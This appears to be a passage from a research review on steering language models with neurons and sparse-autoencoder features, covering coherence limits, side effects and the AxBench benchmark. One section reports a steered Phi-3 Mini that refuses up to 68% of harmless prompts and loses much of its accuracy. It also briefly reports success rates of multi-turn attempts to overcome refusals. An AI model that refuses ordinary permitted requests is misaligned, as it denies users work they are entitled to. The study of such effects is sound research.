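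A polysemantic neuron's output vector may have a large component perpendicular to the intended concept's direction, and this component probably affects later layers. With an SAE feature, the perpendicular component may be a related concept that the dictionary merged with the intended one, or a training error that has no effect on later layers. Nobody knows the true direction for a concept such as baseball, so researchers can't directly measure the cosine between it and the steering vector, and have to look for changes in the model's behaviour.

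Steering with several units at a lower strength can reduce the problem, as in the earlier example of three baseball features, but only if their sideways parts are unrelated. These parts may be related when a method uses many of the same neurons for almost every concept, as DSI did.

### When a single neuron can steer coherently

A large enough push makes any model incoherent, but how large depends on the length of the residual stream. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, measures the push to a single MLP neuron, or dose, against what Liu calls a coherence budget:

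B = ‖r‖ / ‖w‖

Here r is the residual stream at the neuron's layer and w is the neuron's output vector. If r has length 100 and w has length 2, the budget is 50, because 50w is as long as r.

Each later block normalises its input, so the direction of the stream matters more than its length. Liu therefore tracks the cosine between the steered stream and w. Before steering, the two are usually almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem a dose of t gives

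cosine = g / √(1 + g²), where g = t/B

In the example, doses of 25, 50 and 75 give cosines of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83.

As the dose rises, the cosine reaches a trigger value, at which the behaviour changes, and a ceiling, at which the text collapses into repetition or scrambled words. Coherent control is possible only if the cosine reaches the trigger before the ceiling. The control window is the range of doses between the two.

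Liu found a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3 4B that switched the model's output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. Switches of this kind trigger at a cosine near 0.3. The model's text typically collapses when the dose reaches 1.37 times the neuron's budget, a cosine of 0.81. For a neuron with a budget of 50, the control window between the trigger and collapse would run from a dose of about 16 to about 68.

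Steering with a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B makes the model multiply instead of add once the cosine exceeds about 0.3, and its answers start to break down at about 0.75. Every sum has a known answer, so this test doesn't depend on judging the text. A neuron in Qwen3.5 2B that makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible" has a higher threshold, near 0.6. Refusal follows the same pattern, with a threshold between about 0.3 and 0.6.

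Liu located the ceiling by steering with random neurons, 24 per model in the main test, and recording the dose at which fewer than 30% of the word pairs in the output were distinct. This measure detects repetition but not fluent nonsense, which fluency scores in benchmarks are meant to detect. In seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, the text collapsed on average at 1.4 to 1.8 times the budget, but in Gemma 3 4B it collapsed at 0.31 times the budget.

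Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its residual stream, whose length comes almost entirely from one dimension. If a stream has a length of 100 and one coordinate has a magnitude of 99.5, the other coordinates together have a length of only about 10, so a push of 31 is about three times their length. Gemma's ceiling, a cosine of about 0.30, is no higher than the lowest triggers.

Gemma applies an extra normalisation after each MLP, so raising a neuron's activation never took the cosine above 0.19. Steering with SAE features in the residual stream avoids this limit, but the low ceiling should still apply. Yet researchers have steered Gemma 2 successfully with many SAE features. Either those directions disturb the stream less than random neurons do, or Gemma 2 is less fragile than the Gemma 3 model that Liu tested.

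Liu then predicted the ceiling for 15 more neurons, all linked to safety behaviour, before steering them. The predictions were off by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 outside the last fifth of the layers. However, the budget cancels out when the ceiling is expressed as a cosine, so the prediction is nearly the same for every neuron in a model family. The test therefore supports the idea that text collapses at a similar angle for most neurons. Converting that angle into a dose still requires the budget.

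Predicting which neurons had a control window went less well. Liu predicted 11 of the 15 correctly, but answering "yes" every time would have got 10 correct. The weak point is the trigger, which Liu can only estimate from the kind of behaviour. Two of the four mistakes involved neurons in the last layers of Qwen models. These neurons didn't change the behaviour at any dose that kept the output coherent. Liu treats such neurons as a separate case rather than as evidence against the theory, which makes the theory harder to refute.

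The multiplication neuron also shows how attribution can miss a useful neuron. It came last when Liu ranked a pool of 61 neurons by gradient, because its effect is almost zero at very low steering strength and curves upwards as the strength increases. The neuron for Chinese was in the bottom few percent by gradient. Ranking by curvature doesn't solve the problem, since the high-curvature neurons Liu found in a scan of 200 had no effect when steered one at a time. Liu tested only plain gradients, so integrated gradients might do better.

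### Repetition and decaying strength

Constant steering applies the same intervention at every token, even where it no longer makes sense. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 with single SAE features that encourage step-by-step answers to maths problems. At a constant strength of 600, the 2B model wrote "Since Since Since". At 200, it could still solve some problems, but the results remained poor.

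Xie's solution was to start with a strong push and weaken it with each new token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here t counts the generated tokens from zero, α is the initial strength, and ω and k set how fast it fades. With α at 400, ω at 0.5 and k at 3, the strength is 400 for the first token, 119 for the second, 50 for the third and about 3 for the ninth. Xie also rescales the steered vector to the stream's original length, so that steering doesn't outweigh what later blocks add. Rescaling doesn't change the vector's direction, so it can't bring the stream back below Liu's ceiling.

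The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. An answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it, which is lenient.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| SAE feature, decaying strength | 18.9 | 52.2 |
| Average difference between activations with and without worked examples | 13.0 | 58.7 |
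| One word added to the prompt ("Since" for 2B, "to" for 9B) | 18.4 | 51.6 |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3 | 69.7 |

Adding one word to the prompt did almost as well as steering with the feature. The feature therefore seems to help mainly by determining how the answer begins, which would explain why the steering can fade within a few tokens. The rate of fading also needs tuning. On the 9B model, k = 3 gave the best result on GSM8K and k = 4 on another set of problems, while slower fading (k = 1 or 2) lowered accuracy.

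Xie kept the steering strength constant for properties that have to last through the whole answer. One feature made the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B write in capitals in 81.6% of tests, without being instructed to. Neuronpedia's label for this feature is about rules and conditions in user agreements, so someone who strengthened it to get legal language could easily end up with capitals.

### The first measurements of off-target changes

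Researchers began to measure side effects systematically in 2024. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Durmus and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political views. They varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and measured the model's accuracy on medical questions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For all 29 features, accuracy fell little between −5 and 5 but sharply outside that range. Liu's account would predict a shared range like this if a strength of 5 moves the stream about equally far for every feature.

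Even within the usable range, some features had effects that their labels didn't predict. Raising a feature for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, although the label might suggest the opposite. The same change increased the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age bias.

As intended, a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points over the same range. It also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points.

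One explanation for the anti-abortion feature's off-target effects is that its direction partly represents conservative views in general. But in a few preliminary tests, Anthropic found that prompting had off-target effects comparable to those of feature steering. If prompting the model to oppose abortion also changes its answers on immigration, the two views are linked in the model, and a more accurate abortion direction wouldn't separate them.

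Some features had more useful effects. Raising the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. The smaller effects in this study are uncertain because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They also steered the model while it processed each question, which may have changed how it interpreted the question.

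A month later, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) reported a more serious side effect in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and collected the features that were active while it refused one such request. They tested these features on 250 prompts, chose the one that increased refusals most consistently, and clamped it at 10 or 12.

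They compared the feature with a system prompt about safety and with attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus on that prompt. The table shows percentages, and its first two rows come from WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts.

| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Attention steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
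| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 56.4 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Phi-3 Mini never refused a question on the accuracy tests, so the lower scores must come from worse answers. With the feature set to 12, its MMLU score was 11 points above the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues restored the SAE's reconstruction error, so the added direction caused the damage.

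One suggested explanation is that refusal may be entangled with the model's general abilities. A clamp of 12 may also have been too strong for an early layer, whatever the direction represented. Steering with an unrelated direction at the same strength would help tell these explanations apart.

Attention steering also had large side effects. With it, the model refused about as many harmful prompts as with the SAE feature at 10, lost about as much accuracy, and refused more harmless prompts. The system prompt barely reduced accuracy, but it increased refusals much less on WildGuard. It worked better against attempts to overcome the model's refusals over several turns, reducing their average success rate from 55.9% to 29.4%, compared with 32.6% for the feature at 12.

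The comparison on WildGuard probably favours the feature, because the 250 prompts used to choose it came from the same set. System prompts can also have side effects. On harmless prompts from another benchmark, XSTest, the model refused more often with the system prompt (55.2%) than with the feature at either strength (36.4% and 45.6%).

### Predicting side effects before steering

Both 2024 studies measured side effects only after steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them from properties of a feature that are cheap to compute beforehand. When a small push of size α moves the stream along a feature's decoder direction d, the activation uⱼ of a later feature changes by roughly

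Δuⱼ ≈ α(∇uⱼ · d)

The gradient ∇uⱼ points in the direction that raises the later feature fastest. Steering along d has few side effects if d is nearly perpendicular to most of these gradients. This is the problem in the baseball example, extended from one later feature to many.

Duan didn't compute these gradients for the prediction. The main predictors were how closely d resembles neighbouring decoder directions, how often the feature fires with others, and how much d would change the logits if it went straight to the output.

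Duan measured side effects by adding one unit of a feature's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, for 300 features in each of four models. Duan calculated two scores for these effects, stability and collateral. Stability is the average cosine between a feature's effect on the logits in each passage and its mean effect, ignoring the sign. Collateral is the number of later SAE features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

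A simple regression predicted side effects moderately well for features it hadn't seen. The rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.38 to 0.63 for the raw number of later features that changed, and 0.40 to 0.59 for a version of stability that accounts for the sign. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest correlation on both measures.

Duan then used the predictions to select 25 to 32 "clean" features and an equal number of "messy" ones from each model, and steered with them on new passages. Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

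| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.61* | 0.54 | 3.49* | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88* | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43* | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21* | 0.28 |

In Llama, screening reduced collateral by about a quarter but did not clearly affect stability, while in Pythia it improved stability but not collateral. The best predictor also differed between models. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as large, side effects were still predictable, but screening improved stability instead of reducing collateral. A researcher would therefore need to measure side effects for a sample of features in each new model and dictionary before relying on screening.

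Stability in Gemma and Llama was only about 0.2 even for the clean features, so the same steering intervention changed the logits in quite different ways across passages. This is a reason to test a steering vector on varied text, even if it works well on a few prompts.

Duan also steered by only one unit, far less than the strengths of 100 or more that Jørgensen and Hansen used. In GPT-2, the advantage of clean features in causing fewer side effects had already faded at a strength of two. Duan measured changes in later features and logits rather than ability, so the results don't show whether screening would prevent a loss of ability like the one in Phi-3 Mini.

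The formula needs only a direction, so the same approach should be possible with neurons' output vectors. Duan tested only SAE features.

### Language neurons and language features

Changing the output language is a good test of side effects because software can check the language and the answer's quality can be scored separately. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, compared neurons, SAE features and prompting in three base models. They asked each model to translate English sentences into an unnamed "target language" and steered it towards German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. For the prompting baseline, they named the language.

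The evaluation used 100 sentences per language and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows results averaged over the five languages.

| Model | Right language (%): neurons | Right language (%): feature | Right language (%): prompt | BLEU: neurons | BLEU: feature | BLEU: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 96 | 98 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 30.9 |
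| Gemma 2 9B | 25 | 91 | 97 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 91 | 95 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 30.7 |

The feature beat the neurons in all 15 combinations of model and language, but the comparison favours the feature. Zwirner and colleagues tried the three most language-specific features in every layer, between 78 and 126 candidates per language, and reported the one with the highest sum of accuracy and BLEU. They appear to have selected it using the same translations on which they report results. For the neurons, they used Kojima and colleagues' 2024 method and describe no similar search for the best setting. They also don't specify which activations count as neurons.

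Neuron steering did worst in the two Gemma models. If the method steers MLP neurons, Gemma's extra normalisation could also explain part of this failure.

Liu's neuron for Chinese switched Qwen3 4B to Chinese on all 12 prompts, whereas the language neurons produced Chinese in only 1% to 6% of translations in the other three models. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and prompts were different. But they suggest that the choice of neurons and dose matters a great deal, and that neurons can work better than the table shows.

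The feature's low BLEU scores make the translations look worse than they were. The steered models usually translated the sentence correctly but then kept going, adding more text or strings such as "2.2.2.2". Prompting led to much less of this extra output. The steering vector had the unintended side effect of making the models worse at stopping, which a check of the output language alone would have missed.

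Steering at half strength sharply reduced both accuracy and BLEU, while increasing the strength by half raised accuracy and slightly raised BLEU, so the original strength was not obviously too high. Xie's decaying schedule might reduce the run-on text, but weakening the steering too early could let the model return to English.

Zwirner and colleagues then gave Llama passages and questions in English and asked for answers in German, Spanish or Chinese, with 100 questions per language. This test didn't include steering with neurons. Steering alone produced the right language in 38% of answers for German, 80% for Spanish and 82% for Chinese. Prompting alone did so in 36%, 29% and 20%, and steering and prompting together in 84%, 95% and 96%.

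Among the answers in the right language, steered answers were slightly less accurate than prompted ones in each case (71% against 75%, 55% against 62%, and 58% against 65%). These differences are too small to interpret with so few answers. Only 20 of the prompted answers were in Chinese, for example. The prompt was also a weak baseline, because it put the language instruction in a bracketed note after the question, and base models aren't trained to follow instructions.

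### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove an influence instead of adding one. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia 70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

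Marks and colleagues used attribution to find 67 SAE features that contributed to the decisions of a classifier that predicts profession from biographies. One researcher looked at the texts and words associated with each feature, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. This method, called SHIFT, does not require biographies of female professors or male nurses.

They also tried this with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to detecting gender, and did the same for features. This gave the neurons an advantage over SHIFT, which never used that data.

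| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Accuracy for the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT, 55 features chosen by a person | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

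Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% means the output no longer depends on gender. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier gets wrong most often. Removing the features almost eliminated the influence of gender and improved the classification of professions, while removing the neurons helped much less.

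However, a "neuron" here is any single coordinate of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits using hidden activations, which suggests that such coordinates are a weak baseline. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 features to explain most of the behaviour, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half. So 55 coordinates probably hold much less of the gender signal than 55 features, which makes removing 55 of each an unequal comparison. A fairer test would remove enough hidden activations to bring gender accuracy close to 50%, then compare how well each edited classifier recognises professions.

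Marks and colleagues also set features to zero but replaced neurons with their average values. This difference probably matters less than the choice of units, because both operations remove all the variation in a unit and so leave no information about gender in it.

The task may also suit SAE features unusually well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later critique, argues that the task is too simple to be a meaningful test of SHIFT. Biographies are full of words such as "she" and "his", and good dictionaries have features that detect particular words, so these features could be enough to remove the gender cue. A bias that depends on the meaning of a whole passage would be a harder test of both features and neurons.

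## What steering benchmarks measure and what they miss

Most of the studies described so far chose their own behaviours, prompts and measures of success, which makes their scores hard to compare. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) attempts to provide a common test. It compares prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on the same concepts, and reports that SAE features did badly. Later papers report much better results for SAE features and for neurons, but the two papers on SAE features also changed the test.

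### How AxBench works

AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 Neuronpedia labels per layer for Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B version. Neuronpedia's labels include "error messages related to system calls and file operations", so some concepts are hard to work into an ordinary answer.

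For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers that include it, and the model under test writes 72 ordinary answers. Methods that learn from examples use these 144 texts, which cost less than a cent per concept.

To test a method on a concept, the researchers draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of user requests. The steered model answers each instruction at 14 steering strengths, in up to 128 tokens per answer. The researchers use five of the instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and report the score on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to tune.

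GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 3/(0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent answer that strongly expresses the concept but ignores the instruction scores the same as gibberish.

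An answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so a low average means that most answers scored zero. If a method averages 0.165, between 8% and 17% of its answers scored above zero.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
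| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

For prompting, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights. The other methods each add a multiple of one vector to the residual stream. Difference in means gets its vector by subtracting the average activation on ordinary answers from the average on answers with the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a vector both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely.

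SAE features weren't much worse than difference in means, which beat them on 58.7% of concepts, averaged over the four layers and counting ties as half a win. ReFT-r1 did far better than either, but training a vector on the example answers isn't enough by itself to steer well. A vector that Wu and colleagues trained only to make those answers more likely averaged 0.026, the lowest score of any method.

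### What the SAE result tested

Wu and colleagues took each concept from the label of an SAE feature and steered with that feature. If the label was wrong, the feature would score zero on the concept, however strongly it changed the text. A wrong label wouldn't lower the other methods' scores in this way, because they learn from texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the label. The SAE score therefore depends on the accuracy of the labels as well as on the features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and note that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

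They also tried searching the whole dictionary for the feature whose activations on the 144 example texts best separated answers with the concept from the others. This raised the average detection AUC on new texts from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering got slightly worse, which fits the earlier evidence that features for detecting a concept and features for producing it are often different. A dictionary could still contain a good steering feature that neither selection method would find.

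Some of the design favours SAEs. Every concept comes from the dictionary under test, so at least one feature should match it, whereas concepts from an independently written list might have no matching feature. Other parts favour methods that learn from examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers and also judged the results, so a method might gain points just for making Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini. The examples are also easy to tell apart by their wording. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914 on detection, almost as high as the best SAE features.

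The main SAE results come from adding a multiple of the decoder direction. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, and the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088. They noticed that clamping to very low values changed the model's behaviour about as much as clamping to very high ones. Their formula may explain this. It takes the feature's current value to be the raw dot product with the encoder vector, without the offset or the threshold that would set it to zero when the feature is off. If the dot product is −50 and the target is 20, the edit adds 70 units of the decoder direction, instead of the 20 it would add if the inactive feature counted as zero. If their code follows the formula, the low score is weak evidence about clamping in its usual form.

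The result from Wu and colleagues is evidence against a particular way of using SAE features. They did not test any method that steers neurons, so the result doesn't show whether neurons would have done better.

### Filtering out features that don't steer

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench used poor features. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, then dropped features with low output scores, which measure how strongly a feature promotes its associated tokens.

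| SAE results on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original AxBench score. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain came before they filtered out any features.

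Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they drew different instructions or because language models are unstable judges. They did use different instructions and a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o-mini), but they also combined the ratings differently, which could explain much of the increase. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each answer and then averages the results, whereas Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five answers and then take the harmonic mean.

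Suppose one method gets ratings of 1, 1 and 1 on each of five answers. A second method gets 2, 2 and 2 on two answers but leaves the concept out of the other three, which get 0 for the concept and 2 on the other two ratings. AxBench's calculation gives the first method a score of 1 and the second 0.8. Averaging each rating across the answers first still gives the first method 1, but the second has average ratings of 0.8, 2 and 2, which give a score of 1.33, so the ranking reverses. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's calculation, and it gives a much higher one when answers fail in different ways.

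Filtering also removes concepts from the test, because nobody looks for a replacement when a concept's feature falls below the threshold. The scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1, which Arad and colleagues copied from the original paper, still cover all 500 concepts. Features with high output scores tend to be tied to a few particular words, and such concepts may be easier for every method. In this uneven comparison, SAE features under the strictest filter scored higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401) and lower at layer 20 (0.546 against 0.630). Arad and colleagues write that the layer 20 result reaches 90.7% of the best method's score, but 0.546 is 90.7% of LoRA's 0.602 and only 87% of ReFT-r1's 0.630.

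The filtered and unfiltered results use the same judge and formula, so the gains from filtering still show that features with high output scores steer better on average than unfiltered ones. But the filter may remove the feature for the concept someone needs to steer towards.

### Choosing the features first

Jørgensen and Hansen came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several of their Stack Exchange forums, though prompting remained better. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues took a random sample of labelled features and judged every method against those labels. Jørgensen and Hansen instead searched about 131,000 features and a forum's tags for the 50 best-matching pairs, then tested steering on those. They therefore measured how well an SAE can steer towards the concepts it represents most clearly.

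The tags are also simpler than Neuronpedia's labels. "Baseball" is easier to mention in an answer, and easier for a judge to recognise, than a phrase about error messages and system calls. Prompting also scored higher with the tags, which suggests that they are easier for every method. Wu and colleagues reported the LoRA score for models trained on AxBench's concepts. Nobody trained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags, where it would probably score higher too.

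Simpler labels explain at most part of the improvement, because they should have helped steering and prompting about equally. Steering gained more, nearly catching up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, the only one of the three ratings that depends on the label. The selected features therefore seem to match their labels better than Neuronpedia's do.

Jørgensen and Hansen also used other layers, sparser SAEs and clamping. They generated answers to 20 instructions for each pair, then repeatedly chose the strength on 15 of them and scored it on the other five. This gave them three times as many answers for choosing a strength as AxBench had. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues state that they chose it separately for every concept. These differences probably matter less than the choice of features and labels, because when Jørgensen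 and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were roughly as low as in the AxBench paper.

### Neurons on AxBench

Ernst and colleagues followed the original test most closely. They used the AxBench concepts for layer 20 of both Gemma models, the same kind of training texts, the same judge, and the same split of instructions, with five for tuning and five for scoring. The neurons in their study are attention-head coordinates, which DSI selects and adjusts.

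DSI performed about as well as recent dense steering methods when it used as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (2,304 in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B), and about equally well with 1,024 neurons. Smaller sets scored lower. Ernst and colleagues still describe even 64 neurons as on par with dense baselines, though these baselines are presumably weaker than the ones the larger sets matched.

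The largest sets have as many adjustable numbers as a full steering vector, so matching a dense method with them isn't an argument for sparse steering. The result for 1,024 neurons is more interesting, because that is less than half as many numbers as a vector has in the 2B model and less than a third as many in the 9B model. DSI also changes many layers, while ReFT-r1 changes one, so some of DSI's success may come from where it intervenes.

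DSI and ReFT-r1 both train on answers that contain the concept, so ReFT-r1 is a reasonable comparison for DSI. AxBench's SAE features received no such training, so if DSI scores higher than they do, the reason could be its use of neurons or its optimisation. Separating these explanations would require running the same search over SAE features, choosing 64 of them and adjusting their strengths on the same texts.

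### How the choice of strength changes a comparison

Any comparison of two interventions depends on how strong each one is. AxBench compares methods at the strength the judge rates best for each. A researcher could instead give the two vectors the same length, or scale them to change the model's output by the same amount.

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters. A code is the list of feature activations that represents one activation vector. The SAE's encoder produces one code, but other codes can rebuild the vector at least as well from the same dictionary. Zhang and colleagues computed alternative codes with non-negative least squares, a standard fitting method, using only features the encoder had already activated.

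They took pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and chose a group of 6 or 12 features that affect the verb. They replaced the group's activations in one sentence with those from the other and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". They tested both the encoder's code and the alternative code, rescaling the alternative edit to match the encoder's in strength.

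On 304 new prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's edit switched the verb 175 times. When the researchers gave the alternative edit the same total length, it failed to switch the verb on 11 of those 175 prompts and switched it on one other. When they matched the KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move, the two edits agreed on all 304 prompts. Their effects on the gap between the two verbs' logits differed by an average of 0.181 with equal lengths and 0.021 with equal KL divergence. A researcher could conclude that the choice of code sometimes matters or that it never does, depending on the control.

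Matching KL divergence wasn't always best. On 24 prompts where Gemma 2 2B had to choose between "himself" and "herself", matching the lengths of the two edits at each token left a difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching KL divergence and 0.085 for matching total length. Here the two edits pointed in nearly the same direction but spread their length differently over the tokens.

Some of the agreement under KL matching also comes from the method itself, because the researchers adjust the strength using the model's output on the same prompt they then score, and that output includes the two possible answers. When Zhang and colleagues left both answers out of the KL calculation, the edits still agreed more on verbs than without rescaling, but less on gender.

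Someone steering a model has to set the strength before seeing the output. Zhang and colleagues tried this with codes they built to differ as much as possible from the encoder's while producing edits of equal length. In Gemma 2 9B, a single scaling factor chosen on other prompts lowered the average difference only from 0.876 to 0.704, and it increased the difference on 216 of 346 prompts. A strength that matches two interventions on average can therefore leave them badly mismatched on individual prompts.

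The paper compares codes for the same SAE features, so it doesn't rank steering methods. But the same problem can reverse a comparison between a feature and a neuron. Suppose each unit of length along a feature's direction raises the logit of "baseball" by 0.3, while each unit along a neuron's output vector raises it by 0.2. Suppose also that the KL divergence on unrelated text is 0.02L² for the feature and 0.005L² for the neuron, where L is the length.

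| Control | Length: feature | Length: neuron | KL: feature | KL: neuron | Rise in "baseball": feature | Rise in "baseball": neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Equal KL divergence | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The feature performs better when both vectors are equally long, but the neuron does when both disturb unrelated text equally. The second comparison matters more for limiting side effects. A study that reported only one could favor either features or neurons, depending on which comparison it chose.

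### What a good AxBench score can hide

AxBench doesn't measure whether answers are correct. The judge rates how well an answer relates to the instruction, and the prompts Arad and colleagues print for their version tell it to consider only the topic, not how informative the answer is. An answer that is on topic but false can therefore get full marks. AxBench could miss a loss of accuracy like the one the refusal feature caused in Phi-3 Mini, as long as the model kept writing fluently about the right subject.

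One of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples shows how lenient the instruction rating can be. A user asked for names for a YouTube channel that helps students apply to graduate school. With a "dinosaur" feature clamped, Gemma suggested names for a dinosaur channel, such as "Jurassic Jigs". The judge rated the answer 2 for following the instruction and 1.5 overall, although none of the names would be useful to the user.

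AxBench also doesn't measure whether steering changes other concepts. If steering with a feature for anti-abortion views also makes a model more hostile to immigration, the score falls only if the change makes an answer irrelevant or less fluent. The benchmark has no list of related concepts that should stay the same during steering, and it uses its near-miss examples, in which a word appears in a different sense, only to test detection.

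The 128-token limit hides problems that build up over a long answer. Many sample answers stop mid-sentence, so the test can't show whether the model would have finished properly. Failure to stop was the main fault in the earlier language-steering experiment. A short limit may also make constant steering look better than it is, because there is less time for repetition to appear.

The steering tests only measure adding a concept, not removing one. Ordinary instructions wouldn't work for testing removal, because most of them wouldn't lead the model to mention the concept anyway. A removal test would need prompts that normally produce the concept, and a check that the model can still discuss closely related subjects.

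The judge also makes mistakes. It gave Jørgensen and Hansen's "ornithology" biography of Walt Disney a 0 for concept inclusion, which is clearly wrong because the biography has Disney growing up among finches and sparrows. It gave the same score to an answer about a hungry horse from a "cavalry" feature and to a program with a Spanish comment from a "Spain" feature. Those two scores are debatable, since horses aren't cavalry and Spanish isn't confined to Spain.

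Random errors like these would lower every method's score without changing the ranking much. Errors that depend on the method are more serious. A steering prompt usually names the concept, so the model is likely to repeat the name in its answer. A steered feature may instead lead the model to refer to the concept indirectly, for example by mentioning finches or horses. If the judge misses indirect references more often than explicit names, prompting gets an unfair advantage.

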